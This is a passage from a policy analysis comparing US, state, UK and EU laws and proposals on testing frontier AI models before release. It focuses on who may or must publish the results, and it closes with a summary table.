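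*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar House bill, September's American AI Security Act, which would also require NSA access before release. Both bills would give the testing to an intelligence agency, which is less likely than NIST to routinely publish results.

By early December, three stronger bills were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

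- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It is still a discussion draft, following an outline of 19 November, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It relies on private assessors.
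- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, so the public would learn something even without a published report. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, customers would know that any advanced model on sale had official approval. But the approval alone would not show how narrowly the model had passed or which weaknesses the assessors had accepted. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would probably learn more than CAISI does now, so it would matter more who may publish their findings. Most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

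The White House is also relying on private auditors. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive has also called for compulsory outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei calls this an early outline. It is not a bill, so it sets no binding rule on who may publish a government finding.

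Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more specific about disclosure. It would require developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results along with system cards and regular risk reports, and engage at least one independent evaluator. This would give the public more information than many companies now provide, but a summary written by the developer has the same weakness as a system card.

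Embedded evaluators don't guarantee publication either. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, but it recently refused to release the parts it had kept out of METR's report on its research.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments under that framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

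The duty to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators comes closest to making a government test public. But that duty applies to assessments the company makes under its own framework, so a company can argue that it doesn't cover tests CAISI runs for the government's purposes. A company might also redact a finding that federal law required it to keep secret.

SB 53 was in force in July, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6, which did not mention CAISI. If CAISI had tested that model, the law did not make the result public.

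Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Anthropic nevertheless describes safety frameworks and system cards as already compulsory in both states. Illinois passed a law in July 2026, and Mills reports that its disclosure requirements also start on 1 January 2027.

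A state can't easily order a federal agency to publish its files, so these state laws could at most make a developer reveal what the agency told it. Congress could also override them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would do so. If such a bill passed without its own publication rules, the public would know less than it does today. None of the three bills from December would override stronger state laws.

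### Britain

The UK government has not committed to compulsory testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Narayan defended the voluntary system by noting that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That argument weakened two months later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

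The plan so far doesn't seem to include publishing the results. Ministers have told Parliament that UK AISI aims to publish results where possible, but this is a policy that the institute or its ministers can change without a vote. No minister appears to have promised that a future law would require publication.

A testing law could even reduce what the public learns. When Parliament lets a regulator demand information from companies, it often restricts what the regulator can disclose. The Enterprise Act 2002, for example, makes it a crime for officials to improperly disclose certain information about businesses. The UK Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids officials to release, whether or not disclosure would serve the public interest. If a testing law copied this approach, UK AISI might have to withhold findings that it can now publish by agreement.

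Compulsory access would also favour openness. A developer could no longer punish an embarrassing report by withholding its next model, so UK AISI would have less reason to soften its findings. The law's wording would determine which effect was stronger, so Parliament would need to set the rules for publication in the same bill as those for testing.

### The European Union

The EU's powers are the strongest of any in force. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale, have it withdrawn, or fine the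 developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds. Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

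This is narrower than a ban on publication. The Commission could report that a model had completed a simulated attack in seven of ten attempts without revealing anything about how the developer built it. But the protection for investigations could keep even that result private while a case was open. Someone could request the result under the EU's general law on access to documents, but that law lets the Commission withhold it to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

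The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and keep documentation for the AI Office, but it does not require them to publish the full results. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named model by early December. It had held its powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how open it will be.

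### Which proposals would entrench silence?

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the clearest risk of selective publication. It would let a director chosen by the administration decide what to publish, and let developers legally block publication of anything they supply. Warner's bill would give the NSA compulsory access to models without requiring it to tell the public what it learned. The FRONTIER Act would make more information public, but its FOIA exemption would make it harder for outsiders to check the redactions.

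The FRONTIER Act also contains much of the remedy. Congress could apply the act's rules on justifying redactions and its 30-day deadline, counted from the model's release, to the government's own tests. None of the summer's bills does this.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Who must be told | Who may or must publish | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (passed committee) | The renamed CAISI | Congress, in general terms | The director may | Everything the developer supplied, unless it consents |
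| Great American AI Act (draft, never introduced as a whole) | CAISI and licensed auditors | CAISI, about audits | Developers must publish their own reports | Trade secrets and security information; CAISI has no duty to publish |
| FRONTIER Act (July text, since revised) | Licensed private assessors | Commerce Department and the developer | The developer must publish a redacted report | Trade secrets, security information and supplemental reports |
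| Secure A.I. Development Act (introduced) | NSA and approved researchers | Developers, through guidance | Researchers may, within limits | Classified and proprietary information; NSA has no duty to publish |
| Amodei's outline (not a bill) | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | No legal text | No legal text | No legal text |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer, with any outside evaluators | State emergency office, about incidents | The developer must publish a summary | Trade secrets and security information |
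| New York's law (from January 2027) | The developer, with any outside evaluators | State officials, about incidents | The developer must | Trade secrets and security information |
| UK system (voluntary) | UK AISI | Nobody, by law | UK AISI may | Whatever the institute or its agreements keep private, subject to information law |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | The Commission may | Information that Article 78 protects |
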